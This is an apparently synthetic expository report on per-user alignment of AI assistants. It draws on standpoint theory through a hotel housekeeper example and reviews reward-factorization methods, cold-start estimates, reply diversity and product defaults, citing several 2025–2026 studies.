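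The housekeeper prefers tips on pacing herself to any other advice about her quota. This might be because she thinks she is slow, because she thinks the quota can't change, or because she fears the manager will cut her shifts if she complains, and her choices look the same in all three cases. Suppose the hotel then invites staff to comment on the quota. If she thinks she is slow, she may still mainly want the tips. If she thought the quota was fixed, she needs to hear that it isn't, and if she is afraid, she needs to know whether she can comment anonymously. An assistant that had learned only her preferences would keep sending her tips in all three cases.

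Collecting more of her choices doesn't necessarily solve this. Many systems assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is how much they value the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves their product, and therefore every predicted choice, the same. So the same record of choices would fit a person who reliably picks what she wants and one who reliably picks what she doesn't want. The second description of the housekeeper is implausible, but the developer can rule it out only by bringing an assumption about people to the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend better assumptions, for example that people have limited time and attention and make understandable mistakes.

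People also adapt their preferences to their options. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't choose to change his mind, and afterwards he sincerely doesn't want the grapes. The economist Amartya Sen worried that this distorts measures of welfare, since people who have long been poor or ill often learn to want little and then report that they are content. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that societies should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are.

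Poor people who accept bad terms may still know what they want. Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on women's empowerment, has argued that many people who seem to accept such terms are bargaining sensibly with what they have and would take a better offer. Haslanger also points out that people comply with practices they detest because resisting would leave them worse off. The housekeeper may have stopped wanting fewer rooms, or she may want them badly and see no point in saying so. A developer who takes her choices at face value will wrongly conclude in either case that she is content, but one who assumes that her preferences are adaptive may insult a woman who has made a sensible choice.

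Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would address this by aligning an assistant with standards for being a good assistant, rather than with the user's "true" preferences. This helps, since a good human adviser might well ask why the housekeeper needs so much help with pacing. Because the people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards, people other than the user would also help decide how her assistant behaves.

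### The housekeepers compare notes

Suppose the housekeeper cleans 16 rooms a day and has a sore back. (These details are invented.) Her two years of conversations with her assistant show that she is sorest on Sundays, when most guests check out, that she likes short answers, and that she has never asked about her room quota. The assistant can infer a lot from this, and might suggest that she stretch on Saturday night.

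It can't infer that 16 rooms are too many. She has had the same quota for two years, so her record has no days with a lower quota to compare. Another two years of conversations, or even a perfect record of her choices, would have the same gap.

Then eight housekeepers get talking at the bus stop. Six have bad backs or wrists, which most had blamed on age or lifting badly. One used to clean 12 rooms a day at another hotel without trouble. Another points out that the quota counts a room the same whether the guest is leaving or staying on, although a departing guest's room takes twice as long to clean. A third has heard that the manager's bonus depends on rooms cleaned per hour. They now have a hypothesis that the quota is injuring them and that the person who sets it gains from keeping it high.

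Eight people at a bus stop are a tiny sample, and the woman from the other hotel was also younger then. On Haslanger's account, they should check the hypothesis, perhaps against the hotel's injury records, before they claim anything. If it holds up, they can say the quota is unfair. None of them needs to have held that opinion beforehand, so no system could have found it by searching their preferences.

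The housekeepers are also now asking why there are 16 rooms, whereas before, each of them had been asking how to get through them. The assistant had helped only with the question it was given.

A company whose assistant serves thousands of housekeepers could find the link between quotas and sore backs without any of them meeting. This is a serious challenge to the view that understanding must come from a group, and such a finding could be very valuable. But somebody at the company would have to think of looking for it, and the company would then know something about the housekeepers that they didn't. They would still have to learn about it, judge whether it fitted their experience and decide what to ask for. (Personalization can also make it harder for users to compare experiences in the first place.)

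### How well the reply stands up

The most obvious objection is that a user who has reached a standpoint can tell her assistant about it. After the conversation at the bus stop, the housekeeper can type in what she now thinks, and the assistant can then help her draft a letter to the manager. It may do this better than a shared model that hedges every sentence about employers. So per-user alignment is compatible with standpoints.

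An assistant might even help people towards a standpoint. When Toole was at high school, a recruiter from a historically Black college came to offer her a scholarship, but when he met her, he handed her a packet of information and left. She was hurt but didn't understand what had happened. Years later, she learned the word "colorism", which the novelist Alice Walker had used for treating people of the same race differently according to how light or dark their skin is. Toole is light-skinned and biracial, and the recruiter's behaviour now made sense to her. She also began to notice colorism elsewhere, such as on magazine covers.

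An assistant that knew Walker's work could have mentioned the concept to the 17-year-old Toole that evening, although more data about her would not have contained it. Haslanger allows for this, since she applies her account of group discussion to hard cases in which no critical explanation exists yet. Where one exists, people can learn it from others' work. Still, the developer has to decide whether the assistant should volunteer such an idea to someone who only said that her day went badly. If a system stores the housekeeper's new view of the quota as one of her preferences, it will use that view only when talking to her, and the manager's assistant will go on tightening the roster.

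A more political worry is that developers will start attributing standpoints to people based on the groups they belong to. An assistant that treated every housekeeper as an opponent of the quota would be patronizing, and would be stereotyping in the way that the studies of demographic profiles found. But standpoint theory doesn't support attributing standpoints this way. Wylie reports that one of the few things everyone in the debate agrees on is that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give a person a standpoint.

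Whether people need to belong to the group at all is more controversial. As Tilton (2024) shows in *That's Above My Paygrade*, Collins thinks they do, because only Black women have the experiences that give rise to a Black feminist standpoint. Tilton disagrees. If Collins were right, and people without a standpoint were bound to miss important things, socially dominant people would be stuck in their ignorance and could use this as an excuse. She cites a well-known book on misogyny by the philosopher Kate Manne, which sets out to explain what keeps all women in their place but concentrates on straight, white women. Manne's reason was that she would bungle the rest because of her own privileged position. Tilton argues that experience of marginalization helps, but that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve Black feminist ones if they do the work.

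If Tilton is right, the hotel manager could come to understand the quota as the housekeepers do, and a developer who has never worked as a cleaner can't use the excuse that it isn't his place to know. If Collins is right, the developer has to bring in people who have that experience. Either way, he can't find a standpoint in the job or ethnicity field of a user's profile.

Haslanger answers the charge of paternalism by separating whether a criticism is justified from whether everyone accepts it. The eight housekeepers may be right about the quota even though a ninth doesn't care and just wants her tips. Her assistant can tell her what the others found and then give her the tips. It would be paternalistic to withhold the tips until she agreed, but it wouldn't be very respectful to withhold their findings because she hasn't shown interest in them.

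The hardest problem is who certifies that a group has achieved a standpoint. Milanovich discusses a 2024 paper by Liam Kofi Bright, who suspects that "achieving" a standpoint often amounts to agreeing with people who have doctorates in the humanities. Bright would drop the achievement thesis and define a marginalized group's standpoint on an issue as whatever view would win a majority vote of its members. He is thinking of leaders who speak for a group, as a good union representative does, and who should find out what its members think.

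This would suit a developer well, because surveys can estimate how a group would vote. Bright uses the Condorcet jury theorem to show that the result would also tend to be right. The theorem says that if voters decide independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are. For example, if 101 housekeepers each have a 60% chance of being right about the quota, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

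Milanovich replies that misinformation, advertising and internalized contempt also reach marginalized groups, and that a leader bound by the vote couldn't challenge them. Under the theorem, voting compounds the problem. If everything the housekeepers have heard about hard work lowers each one's chance of being right to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. People also aren't independent voters if they have all absorbed the same story. As for the doctorates, Milanovich says that a standpoint was never meant to be a party line. It stays open to revision, and an analysis that doesn't fit the group's experience fails as an analysis.

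Milanovich seems right that a vote isn't enough. But Bright's worry remains, because somebody still has to say when a majority has been misled, and Milanovich admits that the practice of developing a standpoint can exclude people. Haslanger's account partly addresses this worry. A developer can ask whether the people affected compared their experiences, whether anyone could disagree safely, and whether they checked their explanation against outside evidence, all without already knowing what the housekeepers ought to conclude. These questions still require judgement, but a developer who publishes the answers at least lets other people criticize that judgement.

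Preferences that a developer collects from users one at a time don't include what those users might come to understand together. The hotel manager sees the quota as a target that staff should meet, and that understanding is already built into the rosters, the forms and the way everyone talks about the job. The housekeepers don't have a shared understanding of their own until they work it out together. So a system that learns only preferences will tend to fit the manager's understanding better, even if it is equally polite to the housekeepers. Choosing to learn only preferences is therefore choosing a standpoint, and a developer who describes it as just listening to users is evading that choice.

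### Asking for more than a ranking

Developers can collect more than preferences, at a price. The table shows what each method might turn up at the hotel.

| Method | What the developer might learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | She picks the short tip on pacing | Her reasons stay hidden |
| Asking for reasons | She thinks the quota can't change | People find their reasons hard to put into words |
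| Situated annotation | She chose it on a Sunday, in pain, with 12 departures | Slow, intrusive and hard to check |
| Deliberation that includes the manager | A lighter quota on Sundays might be acceptable | Staff may not speak freely in front of him |
| A session for housekeepers only | Six of the eight are hurt, and they suspect the quota | Somebody has to choose who attends, and the result isn't a score |

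Asking people for their reasons is the easiest improvement. Arzberger and colleagues cite earlier research in which it also made annotators' judgements more reliable, apparently because they had to reflect. But people often can't say what they value when asked directly. Interviewers can get round this with methods such as laddering, in which they keep asking why the last answer matters. These methods are slow, involve one person at a time, and produce results that are hard to turn into training data. The housekeeper can also give only the reasons she already has, so if she blames her age for her sore back, the developer will learn only that explanation.

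Arzberger and colleagues propose replacing bare comparisons with situated annotation, in which developers record a person's judgement along with her situation and the values behind the judgement. Developers would collect these records from crowd workers before release and from users afterwards. In the paper's example, a crowd worker under acute stress prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one. Ordinary training would generalize that preference to everyone, whereas a developer who had recorded the stress could limit it to people in that state.

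They offer this as a direction for research, have not tested it, and acknowledge its difficulties. A situation has almost endless features, so somebody must decide which ones to record. Checking quality is also hard, because companies usually catch careless annotators by including questions with known answers or by comparing each person with the rest. Both methods assume that there is one correct answer, so the one housekeeper who says that the quota is the problem would look careless. Privacy is another concern at a workplace, since staff would not want the manager to see a record of who is in pain and who blames the manager.

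Neither method brings users together. Arzberger and colleagues mention deliberation as a way to help people become aware of their values. It also lets people who make claims hear from those who would have to meet them. The manager may know that the hotel can't afford four more cleaners but could easily spread departures over the week. But he may also dominate the discussion. Haslanger cites evidence gathered by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that power over others tends to make people less compassionate and more arrogant. Haslanger therefore thinks it is often important for people to have somewhere to complain to each other first, without anyone from the dominant group correcting them.

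A session for housekeepers alone would provide this, and it comes closest of these methods to consciousness-raising. It can also bring out things that people are too embarrassed to tell an interviewer. But it takes paid time, and the organizer has to decide who counts as being in the same position. If agency staff fear for their jobs in a way that permanent staff don't, they may need their own session. Whoever decides whom to invite is then choosing the standpoint, and if the hotel is buying the assistant, that person may well be the manager.

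The result of such a session is also hard to use in training, because a reward model is trained on scores and the housekeepers have produced an explanation and a demand. The developer could have the assistant mention the explanation to other housekeepers who ask about sore backs, or change what it asks them. Even a developer who can't afford any sessions has to write the assistant's questions. "How can I help you get through your rooms?" takes no more effort to ask than "What makes it hard to finish your rooms?", but only the second makes it easy to answer that there are too many rooms.

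## Fitting a model of each user

Users will answer only a limited number of questions, whatever a developer asks. The housekeeper might compare ten or twenty pairs of replies before she loses patience. The developer has to use those comparisons to predict how she would judge replies to questions she hasn't asked yet.

The most individual method would be to train a separate reward model on each user's comparisons alone. But reward models typically need thousands of comparisons, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out. In its experiments, separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each user as a method that shared information between users. Developers therefore fit most of the model to other people's comparisons and only a small part to the user's own. Whether this step still involves choosing a standpoint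 depends mainly on the part that all users share.

### What users share and what they don't

The usual formula for the reward that a reply earns with user u is:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

The prompt is x and the reply is y. The list φ(x, y) gives the reply's scores on several features, such as brevity or warmth, and the list w_u holds the user's weights, which express how much she likes or dislikes each feature. The dot stands for the weighted sum that Guan and colleagues use in their survey. They call the feature scores "user-agnostic" because a reply gets the same scores whoever reads it.

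To predict which of two replies a user will prefer, the system puts that user's own rewards for the replies into the Bradley–Terry formula instead of the shared scores. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, while B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the housekeeper's weights are 2 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, her reward is 1.9 for A and 1.0 for B, and the formula predicts that she will prefer A 71% of the time. For a colleague with those weights swapped, it predicts 29%.

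The fitting goes like this:

1. The developer collects comparisons from a training population and records who made each one.
2. An algorithm adjusts the features and the training users' weights together, until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.
3. The developer freezes the features. A new user compares a few pairs, and the algorithm fits only her weights.
4. The language model drafts several replies to each of her questions, and she gets the one with the highest reward. (Other methods steer the model while it writes.)

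Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) use nearly the same formula. The method can work with very little data. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers each compare 15 pairs of replies, fitted their weights, and then showed them 15 more pairs, each setting GPT-4o's usual answer against a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be between 57% and 77%, but that is still a good result for 15 answers per person.

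The formula is a simplification. The housekeeper may like short replies during her shift and long ones at home. Guan and colleagues note that most studies ignore such changes because they are complicated to model.

### Codes and written profiles

Some methods describe users without a fixed list of features. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL. A neural network called an encoder turns a user's comparisons into a latent code, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and the reward model takes this code as an input along with the reply. The reward model can therefore represent more complicated tastes than a weighted sum can, but all users share both the encoder and the reward model. Bose and colleagues found that a new user's code hardly changed as she made more comparisons. In a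 test with simulated users by Shenfeld and colleagues, VPL scored 78% after five answers and 80% after twenty, while PReF rose from 77% to 85%.

A developer can also skip the fitting and put a written profile of the user in the prompt. This takes little work, and the user can read the profile. Gârbacea argues that the system must summarize a long history to fit the limited space, which loses some of it, and that a prompt can change how a model talks more easily than how it reasons. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the prompts that participants in the PRISM dataset had written about themselves, and the resulting replies beat unpersonalized ones 62% of the time. PReF reached 77% with five comparisons. A language model judged the replies instead of the participants, so it is unclear how much of the difference real people would notice.

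The methods' ranking is also unsettled. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of users who weren't in its training data. PRISM contains real people's choices, and PersonalLLM contains simulated ones. The 2026 results come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

| Method | PRISM, 2025 test | PersonalLLM, 2025 test | PersonalLLM, 2026 test |
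|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 61.0% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| PReF | not tested | not tested | 81.1% |

LoRe clearly won in its creators' test but lost to an unpersonalized model in a 2026 paper's test. That paper's own new method came first, with 95.1%, so a developer should probably wait for a comparison by people who have no method to promote.

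PersonalLLM has a further weakness for this report's purpose. It creates simulated users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions, so each user's taste is a weighted sum of the same ten scores. Unlike real users, the simulated ones cannot want anything that those scores miss.

### Distinctions that the features miss

Suppose the housekeeper asks how to cope with her quota and gets two replies. One suggests starting with the departures and packing her trolley the night before. The other suggests comparing quotas with the other housekeepers and asking the manager to count departures double. Both replies are friendly, practical and four sentences long, but they differ in whether they treat the quota as her personal problem or a collective one.

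If φ contains only brevity, warmth and practicality, the two replies have the same φ. Their rewards are then equal whatever her weights are, so the formula gives each reply a 50% chance of being the one she prefers. The same is true of every other user.

More feedback doesn't help, however many times she chooses the colleagues reply. When the algorithm fits her weights, each comparison changes them by an amount proportional to φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), which is zero here.

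Two replies seldom match this perfectly, and small differences can make matters worse. If collective advice is usually a little longer, the algorithm will attribute her choices to length and give her longer tips about her trolley.

Some developers write the list of features themselves or have a language model write it. *FaST* (2025) gives examples such as practicality, abstractness, philosophical depth and emotional engagement, each phrased as a question about how much of it a reply has. These would distinguish a theoretical reply from a practical one, but none of them covers whose problem the quota is according to the reply. Researchers who teach robots from human feedback have met the same difficulty. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) says that any finite list of features leaves out part of an infinite range of possible rewards, so the choice of list limits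 what a robot can learn from anyone.

PReF and LoRe learn their features from data, so nobody has to write a list. But the algorithm can only find differences over which the training population disagreed. For the experiment with the 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues learned the features from 84 simulated users. They defined seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits, and had a language model play users with two traits each. When they asked GPT-4 to label the learned features, it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which closely resembled attributes they had started with. None of the simulated users had been given a view on whether a work problem is personal or collective, so the algorithm had no basis for learning a feature for it.

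The developer also decides how many features to keep. On the PRISM data, with 40 comparisons from each user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little further improvement beyond six features. Stopping there is sensible if the aim is average accuracy. But if a seventh feature mattered to only 2% of users and raised accuracy for them from 60% to 80%, the average would rise by 0.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

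LoRe is stricter, because its weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If every feature scores the trolley reply above the colleagues reply, the formula predicts that every possible user will prefer the trolley reply. PReF allows negative weights, so it can at least represent a user who dislikes what a feature rewards.

Leaving out a feature doesn't always mean choosing a standpoint. If φ omits whether a reply uses semicolons, no social position loses much. But if φ omits the difference between personal and collective advice, it suits the manager's understanding of the quota better than the one the housekeepers reached at the bus stop. When the features are learned from data, the developer makes that choice by deciding whom to recruit for the training population and how many features to use. A developer who then presents the features as something the data revealed is evading the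 choice.

### Where a new user starts

Suppose the developer adds the missing feature. A user's weight on it is positive if she prefers advice that treats work problems as personal, and negative if she prefers advice that treats them as collective. The system needs a weight for the housekeeper before she has compared anything, so it usually starts with the population average and lets her answers gradually outweigh it.

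In a simplified version, the average is +0.8 and the developer lets it count for as much as 10 comparisons. The housekeeper's own comparisons point to −0.6. (All of these numbers are invented.) After n comparisons, her estimated weight is:

(10 × 0.8 + n × (−0.6)) / (10 + n)

| Comparisons | Housekeeper's estimate | Typical user's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 5 | +0.33 | +0.80 |
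| 10 | +0.10 | +0.80 |
| 13 | +0.01 | +0.80 |
| 14 | −0.02 | +0.80 |
| 30 | −0.25 | +0.80 |

After five comparisons, the system still recommends the kind of advice she likes less. The estimate turns negative only at the fourteenth comparison, and after thirty it is still less than half as strong as her real preference. A typical user gets the right kind of advice without answering any questions. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest asking new users 10 to 20 questions, so many people like the housekeeper would stop answering at about the point where the system began to recommend the right kind of advice for them.

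If the developer let the average count for only 2 comparisons, the housekeeper's estimate would turn negative at the third, but if it counted for 50, the estimate would not turn negative until the sixty-seventh. A weak starting estimate also has a drawback. People sometimes click on the wrong reply or choose carelessly, and a strong average keeps these errors from distorting the estimates for typical users. The strength of the starting estimate therefore determines how many early mistakes the model makes about typical users and how many about unusual ones. Setting that strength looks like a technical detail, but where unusual preferences are associated with a social position, it is a choice of standpoint.

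PReF pulls new users' weights towards zero instead of towards an average. In the example, this would give the housekeeper's estimate the right sign after her first comparison. But when a user's weights are all zero, every reply gets the same reward, so the reward does not move the system away from what the language model would have written anyway. The housekeeper therefore starts from the model's default, which is a matter of product policy and so not neutral.

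A developer who has no data on the population can have a language model guess where a new user's model should start. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) tested this on several datasets with 100 users each. Before users had made any choices, the guesses predicted what they would choose 5 to 40 percentage points better than an uninformed starting point did. A model fitted to real population data could still do better, almost entirely because the language model's guesses were centred in the wrong place rather than because they were overconfident. All new users still share a starting point, but it reflects the language model's idea of what people want instead of the population's average.

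Real systems sometimes predict the opposite of what a user wants. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested three personalized reward models on users with common and uncommon preferences. On DSP, a dataset of preferred styles, VPL predicted 77% of majority users' choices but only 31% of minority users' choices, when random guessing would get 50%. GPO did about as badly for the minority, at 34%. P-RLHF managed 70% for the minority and 78% for the majority, so failure on this scale is avoidable. Zhao and colleagues blame imbalanced training data rather than an explicit starting estimate, but the result for a minority user is much the same.

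As a remedy, they train a specialized reward model for each preference group, then train a single model to imitate the right specialist for each user. This raised minority accuracy on DSP to 74%, while majority accuracy stayed at 79%. The finished model works without being given a user's group, but somebody has to define the groups for training.

### People can only choose from what the model writes

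Even with good features and a fair starting estimate, the developer learns only from the replies that users get to compare. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, users can't choose it, and the comparisons won't show that some of them wanted it.

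Zhang and colleagues recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to test how common this problem is. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt they prepared a balanced reply and two replies expressing opposite values, and added the model Llama 3.3's usual reply. Each participant picked a favourite reply for 20 of the prompts.

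The main analysis used two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal autonomy. The researchers scored each participant's choices on both dimensions, then scored 21 language models' replies to the same prompts.

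In every country, people were spread widely over both dimensions. When the models answered in English, almost all of them scored in the secular, self-expression corner. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

This figure probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each participant's score on a dimension came from only about seven choices, while the models' scores came from more prompts, so people would have differed a good deal by chance even if they had all held the same values. Another result doesn't have this problem. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, the usual number in this kind of data collection, the set contained a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented reply only 30%.

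The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They used prompts from PRISM, had a language model choose the reply that best expressed a given value, and trained models on the choices. With ordinary sets of replies, none of the four common training methods they tried made the models express the value much more than before. Using replies from 21 different models made little difference, because the replies were all similar.

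The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may vary more. Some of those studied already gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies in Hindi.

Suppose the model suggests talking to colleagues in 2% of its replies about the hotel housekeeper's quota. If she compares 15 pairs of replies, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 suggests it. If the system then picks the best of 16 drafts when she asks for advice, there is a 72% chance that no draft suggests it, in which case the system could not pick that advice even with perfectly fitted weights.

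How people can respond to the replies also matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,095 people's ratings of how toxic replies were. A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale, and keeping disagreements between raters reduced it about 53% more than using the majority's verdict. These models were for everyone, but a per-user system also has to give all its users some scale or button. A user who can only choose between A and B cannot say that both replies miss the point.

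### Values that are harder to steer towards

A developer might try to avoid comparisons by asking users about their values in a questionnaire. The model still has to write replies that express those values, and it may express some better than others. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes security, achievement, tradition and concern for others.

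The study used 152 value profiles, selected from the questionnaires of 959 Americans to differ from each other as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. For each request, a classifier scored every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplied each score by the value's importance to the user and selected the two values with the highest results.

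The researchers compared several ways of using the profiles with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model rated which values each reply expressed. The researchers measured the match with the user's own priorities as a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What the model got | Match with user's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
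| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Whole value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus extra training on each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics hardly helped, which is more evidence against using them as a stand-in for values. Giving the model only the relevant values worked better than giving it the whole profile.

Even with personalization, models matched some users' priorities better than others'. They did fairly well with people who cared most about others, tolerance or safety, and worst with people who cared most about self-enhancement, which covers power, status, achievement and wealth. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped users by their most important value, the strongest method raised the match from 0.24 without personalization to 0.61 for the best-served group, and from −0.04 to 0.41 for the worst-served. The worst-served group gained slightly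 more but remained well behind. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the models' cautious, prosocial training makes some values easier to express than others. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly. The measurements are also imperfect. Selecting values for the prompt made those values only 0.19 points more prominent on a six-point scale, according to 51 people who rated some of the replies. The researchers did not ask people to check the extra training in the same way.

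Self-enhancement describes people who want power, but it also describes a housekeeper whose main aim is to earn more and become a supervisor. Some readers may be glad that an assistant tends not to encourage the power-seekers, but steering the housekeeper towards gentler goals would not obviously be kind. A developer that wants an assistant to discourage certain ambitions can say so in a published rule. Nobody had made such a rule in this experiment, yet users with those ambitions got replies that fitted them less well.

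Users also share the relevance classifier. If it gives a value a relevance of 0, multiplying by the user's importance score also gives 0, however much she cares about that value. The housekeepers and the manager disagree partly about whether a question about a room quota concerns health, achievement or other people's power, but the classifier produces the same relevance scores for both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation can raise different values for different people, and suggest personalizing relevance in future work.

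### How much the remedies change

Defenders of per-user alignment can reply that these are engineering problems, and for several of them good remedies already exist.

A wider training sample helps with both the features and the starting estimate. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on how far a model's error on new users can exceed its error on the training data. With a fixed number of raters, part of the bound remains even if each rater makes infinitely many comparisons, because those comparisons contain no information about anyone else. Adding raters shrinks that part towards zero. With 1,000 comparisons in total, the bound is lowest when 1,000 raters make one each. That isn't quite practical, since one comparison reveals very little about a rater's weights, but it suggests that developers should recruit more people before asking the same people more questions. However, the proof assumes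 that raters are a random sample of the eventual users. If the recruiting platform has few hotel cleaners, hiring ten times as many people from it won't correct the imbalance.

Zhang and colleagues also found that replies varied more when they asked a model to write four at once that "represent diverse values", instead of writing each one separately. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on these sets beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time at expressing a chosen value. The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The technique largely corrects the narrow selection of replies on the two dimensions they measured. On other questions, the selection still depends on what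 the model produces when asked for diversity, and the four replies might differ in personality but give the same advice about the trolley.

If the features are learned from this kind of data, nobody has to write the list by hand. This would probably be the best way to find the difference between personal and collective advice without having thought of it beforehand, provided that the replies differ in this way and enough raters care about the difference. The developer still decides how many features to keep.

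Well-chosen questions can shorten the wait for a new user. PReF picks the pair of replies for which its prediction is most uncertain, and needed 15 such comparisons to do as well as it did with more than 40 random ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that also uses patterns in other people's complete profiles to guess the answers to questions it hasn't asked. This works well for users who fit those patterns, but if most people who like brief replies also like personal advice, the system will treat the housekeeper's taste for brevity as evidence that she wants tips on pacing.

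Asking the user questions can reduce the influence of the starting estimate, but it can't supply a missing feature. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) identifies and asks about features that a person's teaching has left unclear, but it still needs a list of candidate features. For the housekeeper, the trolley reply and the colleagues reply would have identical scores whatever her weights were. The predicted chance of her choosing either one would be exactly 50%, and her answer would give no information about her weights, so an algorithm choosing questions to reduce its uncertainty about them would never show her that pair.

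Of these remedies, only a free-text profile removes the fixed list of features. The housekeeper can write, "When I ask about work, tell me if other people have the same problem," and a capable model can follow this even if no researcher has defined a feature for it. Users are therefore largely free of the shared choice of features for distinctions they can put into words, but not for those they can't yet describe. A model can write the profile from a user's past comparisons, but it will then contain only what those comparisons revealed.

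Somebody also has to decide which parts of the profile to use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got better results from a few relevant values than from the whole profile, and a real user's profile may be much longer than the ones in their study. If the selector classifies a question about finishing 16 rooms as one about time management, it may leave her sentence about other people out of the prompt.

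## Setting the defaults users start from

An assistant still has to answer when a user's profile is empty or when the system leaves out the relevant sentence. How it behaves in those cases is its default. A reward model's starting weights are a statistical default. Companies also write defaults as rules, such as giving both sides of a political question unless the user asks for something else.

No amount of personalization removes the need for defaults. A new user has no history, and someone who never logs in won't build one. Some features also disregard a user's history. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), temporary chats ignore memory and custom instructions unless the user asks for personalization at the start. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has also given "Fast answers" to common factual questions without consulting memory or past chats, even for people who are logged in.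 Unless users turn this off, OpenAI's system determines which questions don't need a personal answer.

People with long histories get default behaviour too. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the memory system added to ChatGPT in June 2026, gives the example of a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas. A good memory system should suggest vegetarian meals without a reminder. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, a big improvement that still leaves many failures.

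Many preferences are also missing from the profile. The housekeeper's profile includes her preference for brief, calm advice, but she has never said whether the assistant should treat her room quota as fixed, so it follows its default.

### How firmly defaults hold

The best general evidence on how defaults affect choices comes from outside AI. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people choose an option when they have to opt in, an effect of that size means that roughly three-quarters end up with it when they have to opt out. The results varied a lot, and in two studies people were less likely to end up with an option when it was the default. Defaults had stronger effects when people took them as a recommendation or felt they already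 had the option.

These studies predate today's chatbots, and changing a chatbot's default differs from unticking a box on a form. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, a user who wants to change a default permanently opens the settings, selects Personalization, checks that customization is on and types into an empty field. This requires her to know what to write. But she can override many defaults for a single conversation just by asking, which isn't possible with a pension form. So the average from these studies might be too high or too low for chatbots.

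OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of users who write custom instructions, choose a personality or edit what ChatGPT remembers, and no other company seems to have published comparable figures. The companies presumably have these numbers, but without them outsiders can't tell how many users keep the defaults.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for people who newly connect their health records to ChatGPT. Unless they have changed their general permissions, ChatGPT can now use the records when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing someone. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of existing Health users had already chosen this setting. It didn't say whether they had found the setting themselves or chosen it when prompted.

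Using the majority's preference as the default is still aggregation, which per-user alignment was meant to replace, even if it seems reasonable. Suppose 1,000 new users have the same tastes as the existing ones. Up to 300 would rather be asked, and if half of those never find the setting, up to 150 people get less privacy than they want. A default of asking would annoy many of the rest, but they would notice at the first prompt and could turn it off, whereas people who never see a prompt get no reminder that they could have one.

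### "Assume an objective point of view"

In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions by who can override them. Guidelines are the loosest. The model normally avoids swearing, for example, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has overridden that guideline without mentioning swearing. A user's history can override a guideline too. User-level defaults are firmer, because they give way only to an explicit instruction from the user or from the developer who built the product. (OpenAI also has rules that no user can change.)

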